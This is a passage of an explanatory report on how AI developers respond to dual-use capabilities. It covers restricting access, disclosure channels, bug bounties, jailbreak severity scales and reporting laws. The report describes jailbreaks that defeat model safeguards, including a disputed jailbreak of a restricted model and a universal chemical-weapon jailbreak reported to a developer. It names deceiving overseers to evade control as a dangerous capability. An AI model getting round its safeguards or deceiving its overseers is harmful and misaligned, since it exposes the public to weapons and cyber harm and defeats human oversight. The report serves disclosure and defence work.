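# What AI developers can do about a reported dual-use capability: immediate mitigation and longer-term countermeasures

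## What a dual-use capability is, and what a developer can do about one

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI model that people can use for defence or other benefits, but also to do serious harm to security or public safety. The clearest example is finding exploitable flaws in software. AI companies, governments and independent researchers test models for such abilities. When a test finds one, the company that built the model (its developer) can respond in two ways. Immediate mitigation means quickly limiting who can use the capability, for instance by blocking some requests or withdrawing the model. Countermeasures are lasting defences, such as repaired software, that reduce the harm even when attackers have the capability. O'Brien and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a proposal for how companies and the US government should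 handle such discoveries.

### The definition

O'Brien and colleagues took their definition from the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in which President Biden set rules for advanced AI. The order covers "dual-use foundation models": broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety. It gives three examples of such tasks:

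- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many kinds of target;
- evading human control or oversight through deception.

A model also counts if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. Adding safeguards, which are measures that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help, doesn't exempt it. This is sensible because safeguards can fail. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add a classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Users sometimes get past both with a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats its safeguards. A jailbreak can be narrow, unblocking one behaviour, or universal, unblocking a whole class. Anyone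 who obtains the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, doesn't need a jailbreak because they can run a copy without the classifier and retrain it to stop refusing.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). A newer order, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises, uses the term "covered frontier model" and ties it to cyber capabilities alone. The 2023 wording no longer has legal force, but it is still a useful starting point because it also covers biology and loss of human control.

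Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained that definitions like this one were too vague. A company that can't tell what counts may report everything to avoid liability, which would overwhelm whoever reads the reports, or may report nothing for fear that a report falls outside the law's protection. The definition also describes the harm but not the benefit. O'Brien and colleagues wanted future versions to mention defensive uses and to add abilities such as manipulating people and acting autonomously for long periods. The size condition is also a problem, because abilities that only the largest models have today may later appear in smaller ones.

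### Why finding a flaw to fix it and finding it to exploit it are the same skill

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The user may intend to repair the code or to break into a system that runs it, and both the request and the work the model does are the same in either case.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When another computer acknowledged a range of data, OpenBSD checked that the end of the range was plausible but didn't check the start. An attacker could send a start value about two billion away from the real one, which made a later comparison overflow and crashed the machine. The difficult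 part for both maintainers and attackers is noticing the missing check and working out what an attacker could do with it. Someone who understands the flaw can use that knowledge either to add the check or to crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, the internet's standard transport protocol.

After that point, the work divides. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates discovering a vulnerability from developing an exploit, the input or program that takes advantage of it. An attacker needs both, so a model that finds flaws well but exploits them badly is less useful to attackers. Anthropic briefly had such a model in Claude Opus 4.6, which turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with the later Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working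 exploits. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and Carlini and colleagues report that the same improvements made the model better at patching.

Removing a model's ability to write exploits would also make defenders' work harder. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, and Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits. With fewer false alarms, people spend less time on each report.

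Other capabilities are harder to use for defense. Better tools for biological design may speed up vaccine development, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, but knowing a pathogen's design doesn't lead to a vaccine as directly as finding a software flaw leads to a patch. They acknowledge that some dual-use capabilities have no such defensive use. The ability to deceive human overseers seems to be one of them, though researchers can still learn from studying it.

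### The 2024 proposal

O'Brien and colleagues published their proposal in June 2024 through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and academia, and revised the design in response to their criticism. They wanted to close a gap between testing and acting. Companies were already checking models for dangerous abilities, but nobody had settled what should happen after a discovery, according to *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter memo on the same plan.

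Their model was coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling a software maker privately about a flaw and publishing it only after a fix or a fixed time. Ninety days is the usual limit. The analogy is loose, as they say themselves. A software maker can usually repair its own flaw, after which secrecy has done its job. An AI developer can restrict its own model, but it can't repair all the software that the model could break, or change how DNA suppliers screen their orders. So the proposal has to bring in many more parties, and it gives them three roles:

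- **Finders** discover the capability. They may be the developer's own staff, contracted testers, government evaluators or independent researchers.
- **A coordinator** receives capability reports, judges which ones matter and passes them on.
- **Defenders** can reduce the harm. They include government agencies, AI companies, firms that rent out computing power, and businesses in the threatened sector.

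The developer is often a finder and nearly always a defender. A capability report, unlike an incident report, can be made before anyone has been hurt, and Kraprayoon and colleagues give this as their reason for focusing on capabilities.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to place the coordinator inside the US government. They estimated that 15 staff and about $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. The nearest counterpart in 2026 is Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse which, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, coordinates the checking, disclosure and repair of software flaws that AI has found. Its job is narrower because it takes in the flaws themselves, whereas the proposed coordinator would take in reports that a model can find such flaws, along with reports about biology and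 other risks. Experts interviewed for Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* said the government had promised too much even for this narrower job.

### What the developer can do

A report is worth little unless somebody can act on it, so the proposal includes a table of possible responses for each kind of defender. Governments can study the likely impact, use the capability defensively, pass laws, and share warnings with allies or tighten export controls. Firms that rent out computing power can protect the models they host, keep records, and refuse to run a dangerous one. Cybersecurity companies can work with AI developers to find and patch flaws in critical infrastructure, and gene synthesis companies can improve their screening. The developer's part of the table has five entries:

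| Type of response | Action | Detail in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigate immediate risk | Restrict access to deployed models that may present a risk | Limit who uses the model, how often, which capabilities they can reach or what they may use it for; or decommission it |
| Mitigate immediate risk | Pause development or deployment of the model | Keep the pause until proper countermeasures exist |
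| Mitigate immediate risk | Secure the model's weights and other important intellectual property | Prevent theft and misuse |
| Help develop countermeasures | Lend governments top-tier AI expertise | The precedent is the US advisory board of scientists on biosecurity |
| Help develop countermeasures | Help governments use the model to identify critical vulnerabilities or other risks | Look for software flaws, or for the worst uses of the capability; the UK's AI Safety Institute was building the capacity to evaluate advanced models |

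The entry on pausing links the two halves of the table, because a pause that lasts until countermeasures exist will last indefinitely unless somebody builds them.

In both countermeasure entries, the developer works through governments. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model directly to a limited group of companies and open-source developers under a programme called Project Glasswing. The proposal lists such partnerships as something cybersecurity companies might do, but here Anthropic chose the partners and set the terms, so it had a larger part in the defence than the table suggests.

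O'Brien and colleagues also recommend that developers prepare by setting up a clear channel for reports from outsiders and writing incident response plans. The plans should specify, for a given capability, which steps to take and which agencies and companies to involve. Developers should also meet those partners regularly and rehearse with them. This preparation is meant to keep developers from spending the first weeks after a discovery finding out whom to contact.

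### Two preconditions, and the time they buy

The scheme works only if defenders finish before attackers begin. O'Brien and colleagues therefore rest it on two preconditions, at least one of which must hold:

- **Limited awareness:** malicious actors don't yet know that the capability is available.
- **Limited access:** they know about it, but have no AI system that possesses it.

For the danger that a model itself escapes control they add another requirement, that security be good enough to contain it.

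Each precondition extends lead time, the period between the developer's discovery and when attackers can use a comparable capability. While attackers are unaware of the capability, they have no particular reason to steal this model, look for a jailbreak or copy the methods behind it. Keeping them unaware takes little effort, but a leak, a spy or a single social media post can permanently end that protection. The proposal therefore strongly emphasizes passing information securely from finder to defender.

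A developer can keep access to a capability limited even after the public learns about it. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's abilities in detail on the day it announced the model, so from then on the defence depended on who could use it. Access restrictions, a pause in deployment and secure weights all help keep access limited. That protection is lost immediately if someone steals the weights, the developer publishes them too early, or an untrustworthy employee has overly broad permissions. Even if none of that happens, it weakens over time as other developers build models with similar abilities.

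Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains why it is so hard to stop others from catching up with the leading developers. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive each year, but once someone has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. An attacker who wants to break into a power grid needs a model good enough for the job, not the best one available. A regime that tried to keep that capability scarce would have to monitor more and more people and machines, and would become less and less effective. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that restriction becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. OpenAI, in its cybersecurity action plan, also considers it unlikely that a few leading American laboratories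 will keep advanced cyber capability to themselves for long.

Immediate mitigation on its own therefore postpones the harm. A model of the contest by Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, shows the reason in a small formula. In each round, an attacker with a working exploit does damage

d × (1 − c),

where d is the damage if every machine is exposed and c is the share of machines that have the patch. That share stays at zero until the software maker ships a patch, and then grows by a fixed amount per round until it reaches one. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of all machines install the patch each week. Attackers who arrive five weeks after it ships can still hit half the machines, and those who arrive after ten weeks can hit none. But if nobody has written the patch, c is still zero, and the attackers do the full damage d whether the developer has held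 them off for ten weeks or for fifty. (Real patching is worse than this, since some machines never update.)

Defenders need the extra time because they have more to do. They must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and build one exploit. The patch can also help the attacker, who compares the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Landolt and colleagues find that releasing a new model to everyone at once leaves this imbalance in place. Withholding it from everyone does too, because both sides continue using the previous generation. Releasing it to defenders first gives them an advantage. The numbers behind this result are rough, since a panel of language models estimated the capabilities used to calculate it, but the reasoning doesn't depend much on them.

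Delay still has some value. Toner favours limited efforts to slow the spread of a capability because they lengthen the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time society has to prepare. She also warns that the buffer may be too short, that the necessary repairs may be too hard, or that a new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. The lead time developers get differs between capabilities and has to be established from evidence.

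### A full response, step by step

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the whole process with an invented case. (They have a second one, about a tool for designing viruses.)

1. **Discovery.** A leading AI company is partway through training a model. Its evaluators find that the model has made a leap in autonomously detecting and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company has not yet deployed it.
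2. **Report.** The company goes straight to the government coordinator.
3. **Triage.** The coordinator passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the working group of defenders on cyber threats.
4. **Immediate response.** CISA verifies the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile the developer strengthens security around the model and puts restrictions on its deployment in place.
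5. **Longer-term response.** Federal agencies, including those responsible for individual sectors of infrastructure, work with the developer to find flaws across several sectors so that the owners can patch them. Policymakers also require AI developers to guard against theft by foreign adversaries.
6. **Outcome.** Over the next year, cyberattacks on US infrastructure succeed much less often. An adversary then develops a similar model and tries to use it, with minimal effect.

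The developer acts at almost every stage. Its restrictions in step 4 keep the capability away from attackers for about a year, and the patching in step 5 makes the adversary's model nearly harmless when it arrives. If the developer had stopped after step 4, the adversary would have found the same flaws still unpatched.

The story is favourable. The developer finds the capability before anyone outside can use the model, so both preconditions hold at the start, and the coordinator already exists. Above all, the owners of the infrastructure install their patches in time. In reality, that may be the slowest step. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, after about a month of testing, Carlini and colleagues reported that software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Later evidence is more encouraging, at least for large technology firms.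 *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that those with early access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it, and found no sign that attackers had exploited the additional flaws.

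## Receiving a report and judging how serious it is

A developer's own evaluators can take a worrying result straight to the people who decide on releases, and testers who work under contract or for a government know whom to contact. An independent researcher who finds a problem in a model already on the market can use only the channels the company has opened. Developers had little precedent to follow when the 2024 proposal asked them to open such channels. Axios reported in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that, as of August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

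### Reports of a capability and reports of a jailbreak

A capability report may show that a model can do something new, such as write working exploits for a well-defended browser, or that a safeguard fails, giving the public access to an ability the developer already knew about and believed it had blocked. A developer can often respond to a jailbreak report by retraining a classifier. There is no such fix for a newly discovered capability, so the developer has to decide whether to restrict the model and whom to warn.

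Outsiders see only a deployed model's answers, so they often can't tell why it gave a dangerous one. A safeguard may have failed, the developer may not have known that one was needed, or the developer may have chosen to allow such requests because defenders rely on them.

This confusion mattered in June 2026, when Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos that Anthropic had just released. Their report led to export controls that took the model offline. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the severity as contested. Officials cited a highly credible partner, while Anthropic spoke of a potential narrow jailbreak. Anthropic showed the government's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who said the company wasn't paying her. The report described IT experts asking Fable to help find and patch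 bugs. She called this "the model working as intended" in an *Atlantic* article that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic has since published a list of the cyber requests it means to block, so a finder can at least check whether the company intended to allow an answer.

### Where an outsider can report

Anthropic has several channels for receiving reports. Under terms Anthropic set in May 2026, its public bug bounty pays for flaws in its infrastructure and code. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which people can report by email instead. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a separate programme for biology, which researchers must apply to join. In July 2026, the company added a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports from security researchers.

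In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave (2026) compared these arrangements with those of other developers and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both have used the reporting channels. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the companies.

| Channel | What it accepts | Payment for jailbreaks | Confidentiality |
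|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public bug bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code; jailbreaks go to an email address | None offered | Finders wait for written confirmation before telling anyone about a flaw |
| Anthropic, biology programme | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Up to $35,000 each | Non-disclosure agreement, which covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed |
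| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, from anyone | None | No agreement to sign; finders coordinate the timing of publication and may tell other companies |
| OpenAI, bounty programme | Jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, from accepted applicants | Bounty | Non-disclosure agreement over all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
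| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside the product; the disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | None | – |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address; the bounty excludes jailbreaks | None | – |
| Meta | Excludes jailbreaks | None | – |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main criticism is sound. Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their formal programmes, and the rest accept them in only one or two fields, on very different terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's biology and cyber programmes to outside pressure, since the company opened the cyber channel after the government had intervened over Fable 5. Biology may still justify more secrecy, because protecting people against a pathogen takes longer than patching software. That is a reason to keep harmful answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a researcher can never mention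 a jailbreak that Anthropic has already fixed.

Researchers outside the bounty programmes have some ways to report a weapons jailbreak, so the claim that they have nowhere safe to do so goes a little too far. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* links to a form for universal biological jailbreaks, and there is also the email address. But developers may not act on reports sent through such routes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

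Google has defended its exclusion by saying that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right, it still needs to learn about the jailbreaks. Its feedback buttons let users complain about a single answer but not describe the method that produced it.

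Also, none of the channels in the table invites reports that a model has a new dangerous ability when no safeguard has failed. Better jailbreak programmes wouldn't close this gap. The 2024 proposal called for intake procedures for such reports.

### What protects the finder

Testing a model for dangerous answers usually breaks the developer's usage policy. Software companies handle the same problem with safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. Under Anthropic's bug bounty terms, researchers must test only in order to report, avoid harming systems or other people's data, exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, and make no threats or demands for payment. In return, the company promises to take no legal action and to acknowledge a submission within three business days.

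The promise has limits, since Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. It also covers research on "vulnerabilities" under a policy that excludes jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that it clearly protects someone who reports a jailbreak. Researchers in the biology programme are better protected, because Anthropic gives them free access to a copy of the model for authorised testing.

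In return, researchers accept a non-disclosure agreement. Companies have good reason to want one, because publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed makes it available to attackers. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure already addresses that risk with a time-limited embargo, during which the finder can still privately warn others affected by the flaw. An indefinite agreement removes the time limit and perhaps the freedom to give those warnings. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* encourages researchers to report a flaw separately to every AI company it affects, yet members of the biology programme may not reveal a jailbreak outside it without the company's consent. Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models are the most important to share, but a researcher who has signed the agreement can't be sure of being allowed to share them.

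Strict terms may also drive finders away. Commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to the agreement attached to OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, and one with relevant interests hesitated to sign it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that covers full prompts and harmful answers. It would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed, and would exempt reports to governments and other affected developers.

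### Who checks a report, and who escalates it

At present, the company that built the model both receives the report and judges how serious it is. Its staff try to reproduce the finding, grade its severity, and decide whether to tell senior management or anyone outside the company. Getting their attention can be hard, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to go through personal contacts. Even with many such contacts, Gleave's organisation found that companies listened but disputed the severity, set their own timetable for fixes and did not guarantee that they would act. Companies may also have a legal motive not to answer a report, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone suing for negligence.

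Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose moving this work to an independent clearinghouse that would take in reports all year, grade them, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and publish figures on how long fixes take. Part of this already exists in FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers from several American universities released in July 2026. It sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. The tool still depends on developers choosing to respond.

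CNAS proposes giving this job to the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, would work with the National Security Agency to reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, try them on other companies' models, grade the risk and authorise publication. Testing other companies' models is the most useful addition, because the results largely determine how serious a finding is on the scales that companies now propose. A developer can also test its rivals' public models, but a central body could do it the same way each time.

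### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, so that developers and governments could discuss a finding in the same terms. Quartz (2026) named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on it. The grader scores four things:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (uplift) | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing scanners or public exploit tools do as much | Expert-level output, or a large acceleration of experts' work, with severe consequences |
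| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many distinct offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Little skill, and success within a try or two |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it confidential | Already public |

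Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of expertise. A jailbreak that only a specialist in language models can operate is hard to weaponize, but it could still offer a large capability gain if it produces work that would impress a professional hacker. Unreliable output lowers the gain, because an attacker who must sort good results from bad needs the expertise that the model was meant to replace.

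The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while help with a simple database attack covered in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

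Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding scores works like adding logarithms, which multiplies the underlying quantities. If one jailbreak helps each attacker twice as much as another, and twice as many attackers can get it, it does roughly four times the harm. This also makes sense of the special rule for capability gain. When the gain is zero, the product should be zero, however many people know the technique and however easily they can use it. But a plain sum would still give a famous, easy and broad technique points on the other three axes. So Anthropic stops scoring when the capability gain is zero and records the finding as CJS-0.

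In all other cases the calculated level is a floor. Graders may raise it but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to go higher:

- the jailbreak has produced something dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software;
- the developer has no fix in prospect, because the technique exploits something fundamental in the model;
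- the jailbreak combines with other unfixed ones into something materially worse.

The first of these corrects a weakness in the sum. A technique that finds only one flaw scores zero for breadth, even if that flaw is in half the world's servers.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Business Standard's *AI jailbreak* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the forum's members. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. Its four axes, each scored from zero to three, are nearly the same as the draft's. The framework groups capability gain and scope under "severity", and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under "likelihood". As in the draft,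 capability gain limits the result. Without that limit, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new could score nine points out of twelve.

The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Anthropic still labels its scale an early draft. Both cover only cyber capabilities, so no equivalent shared scale exists for biological jailbreaks.

### Log4Shell at three dates

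Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the common logging component Log4j that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. *Log4shell* notes that the flaw scored 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual measure of severity for software flaws. The jailbreak scale instead measures what an attacker gains from a model that finds the flaw, which depends on when the model finds it.

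Anthropic considers a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, both in December 2021, when it assumes no other tool could find the flaw, and today. The same rule can be applied to the days just after the flaw was disclosed on 9 December 2021. ITPro's *Log4Shell* reported that the security firm Check Point saw 40,000 attempted attacks in the first 12 hours and 830,000 after three days. By then, attackers did not need a model to tell them about the flaw.

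| Date of the jailbreak | What attackers already have | Capability gain | Effect on the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before disclosure | No tool that finds the flaw | Large | Serious; graders could raise it further because the flaw is new, critical and widespread |
| Three days after disclosure | The flaw's existence is public and attacks are under way | Little or none | Low or zero |
| Today | Every scanner detects it | None | CJS-0 |

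The model does the same thing in each row. In the last row, unpatched machines are still in danger, but the jailbreak doesn't add to that danger. Fixing this jailbreak urgently would take staff away from jailbreaks that increase the danger.

### The moving baseline

If a scale measures gain over existing tools, each model that companies release can lower the score of a jailbreak in the next one, because it adds to the tools that attackers already have. The Fable 5 dispute shows how this could happen. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic tested less capable models and found that they could reproduce the behaviour behind the export controls. The models included GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A company can therefore cite its own earlier products as evidence that a jailbreak of its latest one gives attackers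 nothing new.

This is still the right comparison for deciding what to fix first. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, blocking it in one model barely slows them and makes the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic applies this reasoning to its classifiers too, so it wants Fable to find flaws that many other models can find and to refuse to find those that only Fable could.

Comparing each model with its predecessor is a misleading way to judge how dangerous models have become. If each of five releases is slightly better at attacking than the one before, a jailbreak of any of them gets a low score because the gain is small, yet an attacker with the fifth model is far ahead of one with no model. To measure the total change, the grader needs a second score against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year. The industry hadn't agreed on a baseline before these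 scales appeared. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice an open question.

The definition of "existing tools" matters even more. Anthropic counts widely available models and publicly deployed resources, but it's unclear whether this covers a rival's model that gives the same dangerous help only after a jailbreak. If it does, two companies with equally weak safeguards could each cite the other's model and score zero. A sound baseline would include only what attackers can obtain in practice, at a comparable cost and level of skill. Open-weight models plainly belong in it because nobody can recall them.

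0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10, with up to four points for the share of companies and models it works on and the rest for how flexible the technique is and how dangerous its output is. It doesn't account for how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do. A jailbreak that works everywhere therefore scores high with 0DIN, while Anthropic's scale could give it a zero because the same help is widely available. 0DIN's score is better for showing how weak safeguards are across the industry, and Anthropic's is better for estimating how much one more failure adds to what is already available.

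An old decision can also become outdated when the baseline changes. A jailbreak that unlocks nothing new in a weak model may still work on its stronger successor, which has many more capabilities to unlock. Developers should therefore keep the reports they rated zero and closed, and retest those techniques on each new model.

### Companies grading their own products

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a developer that boasts about its model's resistance to attack has a reason to underrate successful attacks. Resilient Cyber compares this arrangement to software vendors maintaining their own severity scores. The floor rule addresses only part of the problem, because it stops a company from lowering the severity level after the calculation but still lets the company supply the scores used in it. The most influential judgement is whether capability gain is zero, which ends the assessment, or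 one, and this judgement is also among the easiest to dispute.

Publishing the scale still helps, because outsiders can now dispute a particular score. Previously, finders couldn't see the internal rubric, and they still can't in Anthropic's biology programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also let finders appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published totals. That seems proportionate, since it leaves urgent fixes with the people who can make them and would reveal habitual under-grading.

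Resilient Cyber would rather move the scale itself to a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that already maintains a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Under the Frontier Model Forum's version, no single company controls the scale, but the industry still does. CNAS proposes its own axes and would have the government do the grading. One axis, depth, records whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task the model carries out alone. Neither industry scale has a separate axis for this.

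### From a score to a decision

The 2024 proposal recommended a different kind of system. It wanted developers and agencies to agree on a common language for triage, ideally a version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon and the US cybersecurity agency CISA developed for software flaws. An analyst using SSVC follows a decision tree. In CISA's version the questions are whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how badly it could affect essential services and public well-being. The answers lead to an instruction:

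- **Track:** fix the flaw in the normal update cycle (a variant, Track*, adds closer monitoring).
- **Attend:** involve supervisors and fix it sooner than usual.
- **Act:** involve the organisation's leadership and fix it as soon as possible.

A CJS-3 rating means a jailbreak is serious, but someone must still decide what to do about it. The same is true of software flaws. According to Resilient Cyber, CISA stopped using CVSS scores to set federal repair deadlines and adopted SSVC because a severity score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed.

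The jailbreak scale has a similar gap. Its discoverability axis measures how easily attackers could obtain a technique, but no axis records whether they are using it. A developer can often find out by searching its own logs, and it should prioritize a medium-level jailbreak that a criminal group is already using over a high-level one that only its finder knows. Severity also depends on the setting. Resilient Cyber gives the example of a technique that can do far more damage when used on an agent with access to a company's live systems than on a customer-service chatbot.

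SSVC also lets different organisations reach different decisions from the same facts, which suits capability reports. The developer may need to act at once while a hospital only needs to install its next update, or the other way round. SSVC's questions don't depend on a safeguard having been broken, so an adapted version could handle a report of a new capability, which can't be graded on the jailbreak scale.

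The adaptation would have to change the question about exploitation. With a software flaw, it is fair to wait until there is evidence of attacks and then hurry. But a capability report is supposed to arrive before any attack, so a tree that required such evidence would recommend Track during the period when defenders could use their lead time. The question should instead be how soon attackers are likely to have a comparable capability and how long the countermeasures will take. If the countermeasures will take longer, the recommendation should be Act, even if there have been no attacks.

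## Whom the developer must tell, and what the law requires

Once a developer has judged a finding serious, it has to decide whom else to tell, such as a government, other AI companies, or people who can reduce the harm, like software makers. The law leaves most of this choice to the developer. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers to report incidents urgently, but a dangerous capability that nobody has misused usually doesn't count as an incident.

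### Why a developer would owe anyone a warning

The argument for a duty is that the developer made the capability, knows it best, controls access to it and profits from it, though these facts don't all support the same duty.

Someone who digs a trench across a road has to fence it and warn drivers because they created the danger, even if the digging was lawful and useful. Likewise, a developer owes a warning about a dangerous capability even if it never intended to create it, as with Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits. If a rival would soon have built the same thing, restricting the model gains less time, but a warning becomes more urgent because defenders have less time than they realise.

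At first the developer may also be the only party that knows about the capability, which is a reason to tell others, since nobody else can warn them. The developer knows the model, but it usually doesn't know which hospitals run the vulnerable software or which groups are trying to obtain a pathogen, so it has good reason not to decide alone.

Control over access supports a duty to act, since only the developer can block requests or withdraw the model. This no longer applies once the weights are public. Profit matters mainly for deciding who should pay. Of the four grounds, it is the weakest reason to warn people, because a charity that gave the same model away would have just as much reason to warn them.

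Companies have a conflict of interest when deciding whether to report a dangerous capability, because they lose sales if the report leads to restrictions. They may also gain from exaggerating, because a frightening announcement advertises how powerful the model is. Companies can reply that nobody else is able to act in the first hours, which is true but only justifies relying on them for the first steps. They can also reply that hiding a danger would expose them to lawsuits and a ruined reputation, but that happens only if somebody finds out.

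Leaving everything to a government is also risky, because it could favor its political allies. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives the example of an administration that secretly grants one party's national committee early access to a new model and denies it to the other's. It seems best to divide the work, so that the developer acts at once and someone with different interests sees the evidence. The duty to report is then especially important, because outsiders can't check a decision they haven't heard about.

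### What the three laws require

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places extra duties on "large" ones, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as finalized in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's definitions. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can meet the Act's safety and security duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets those duties.

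| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
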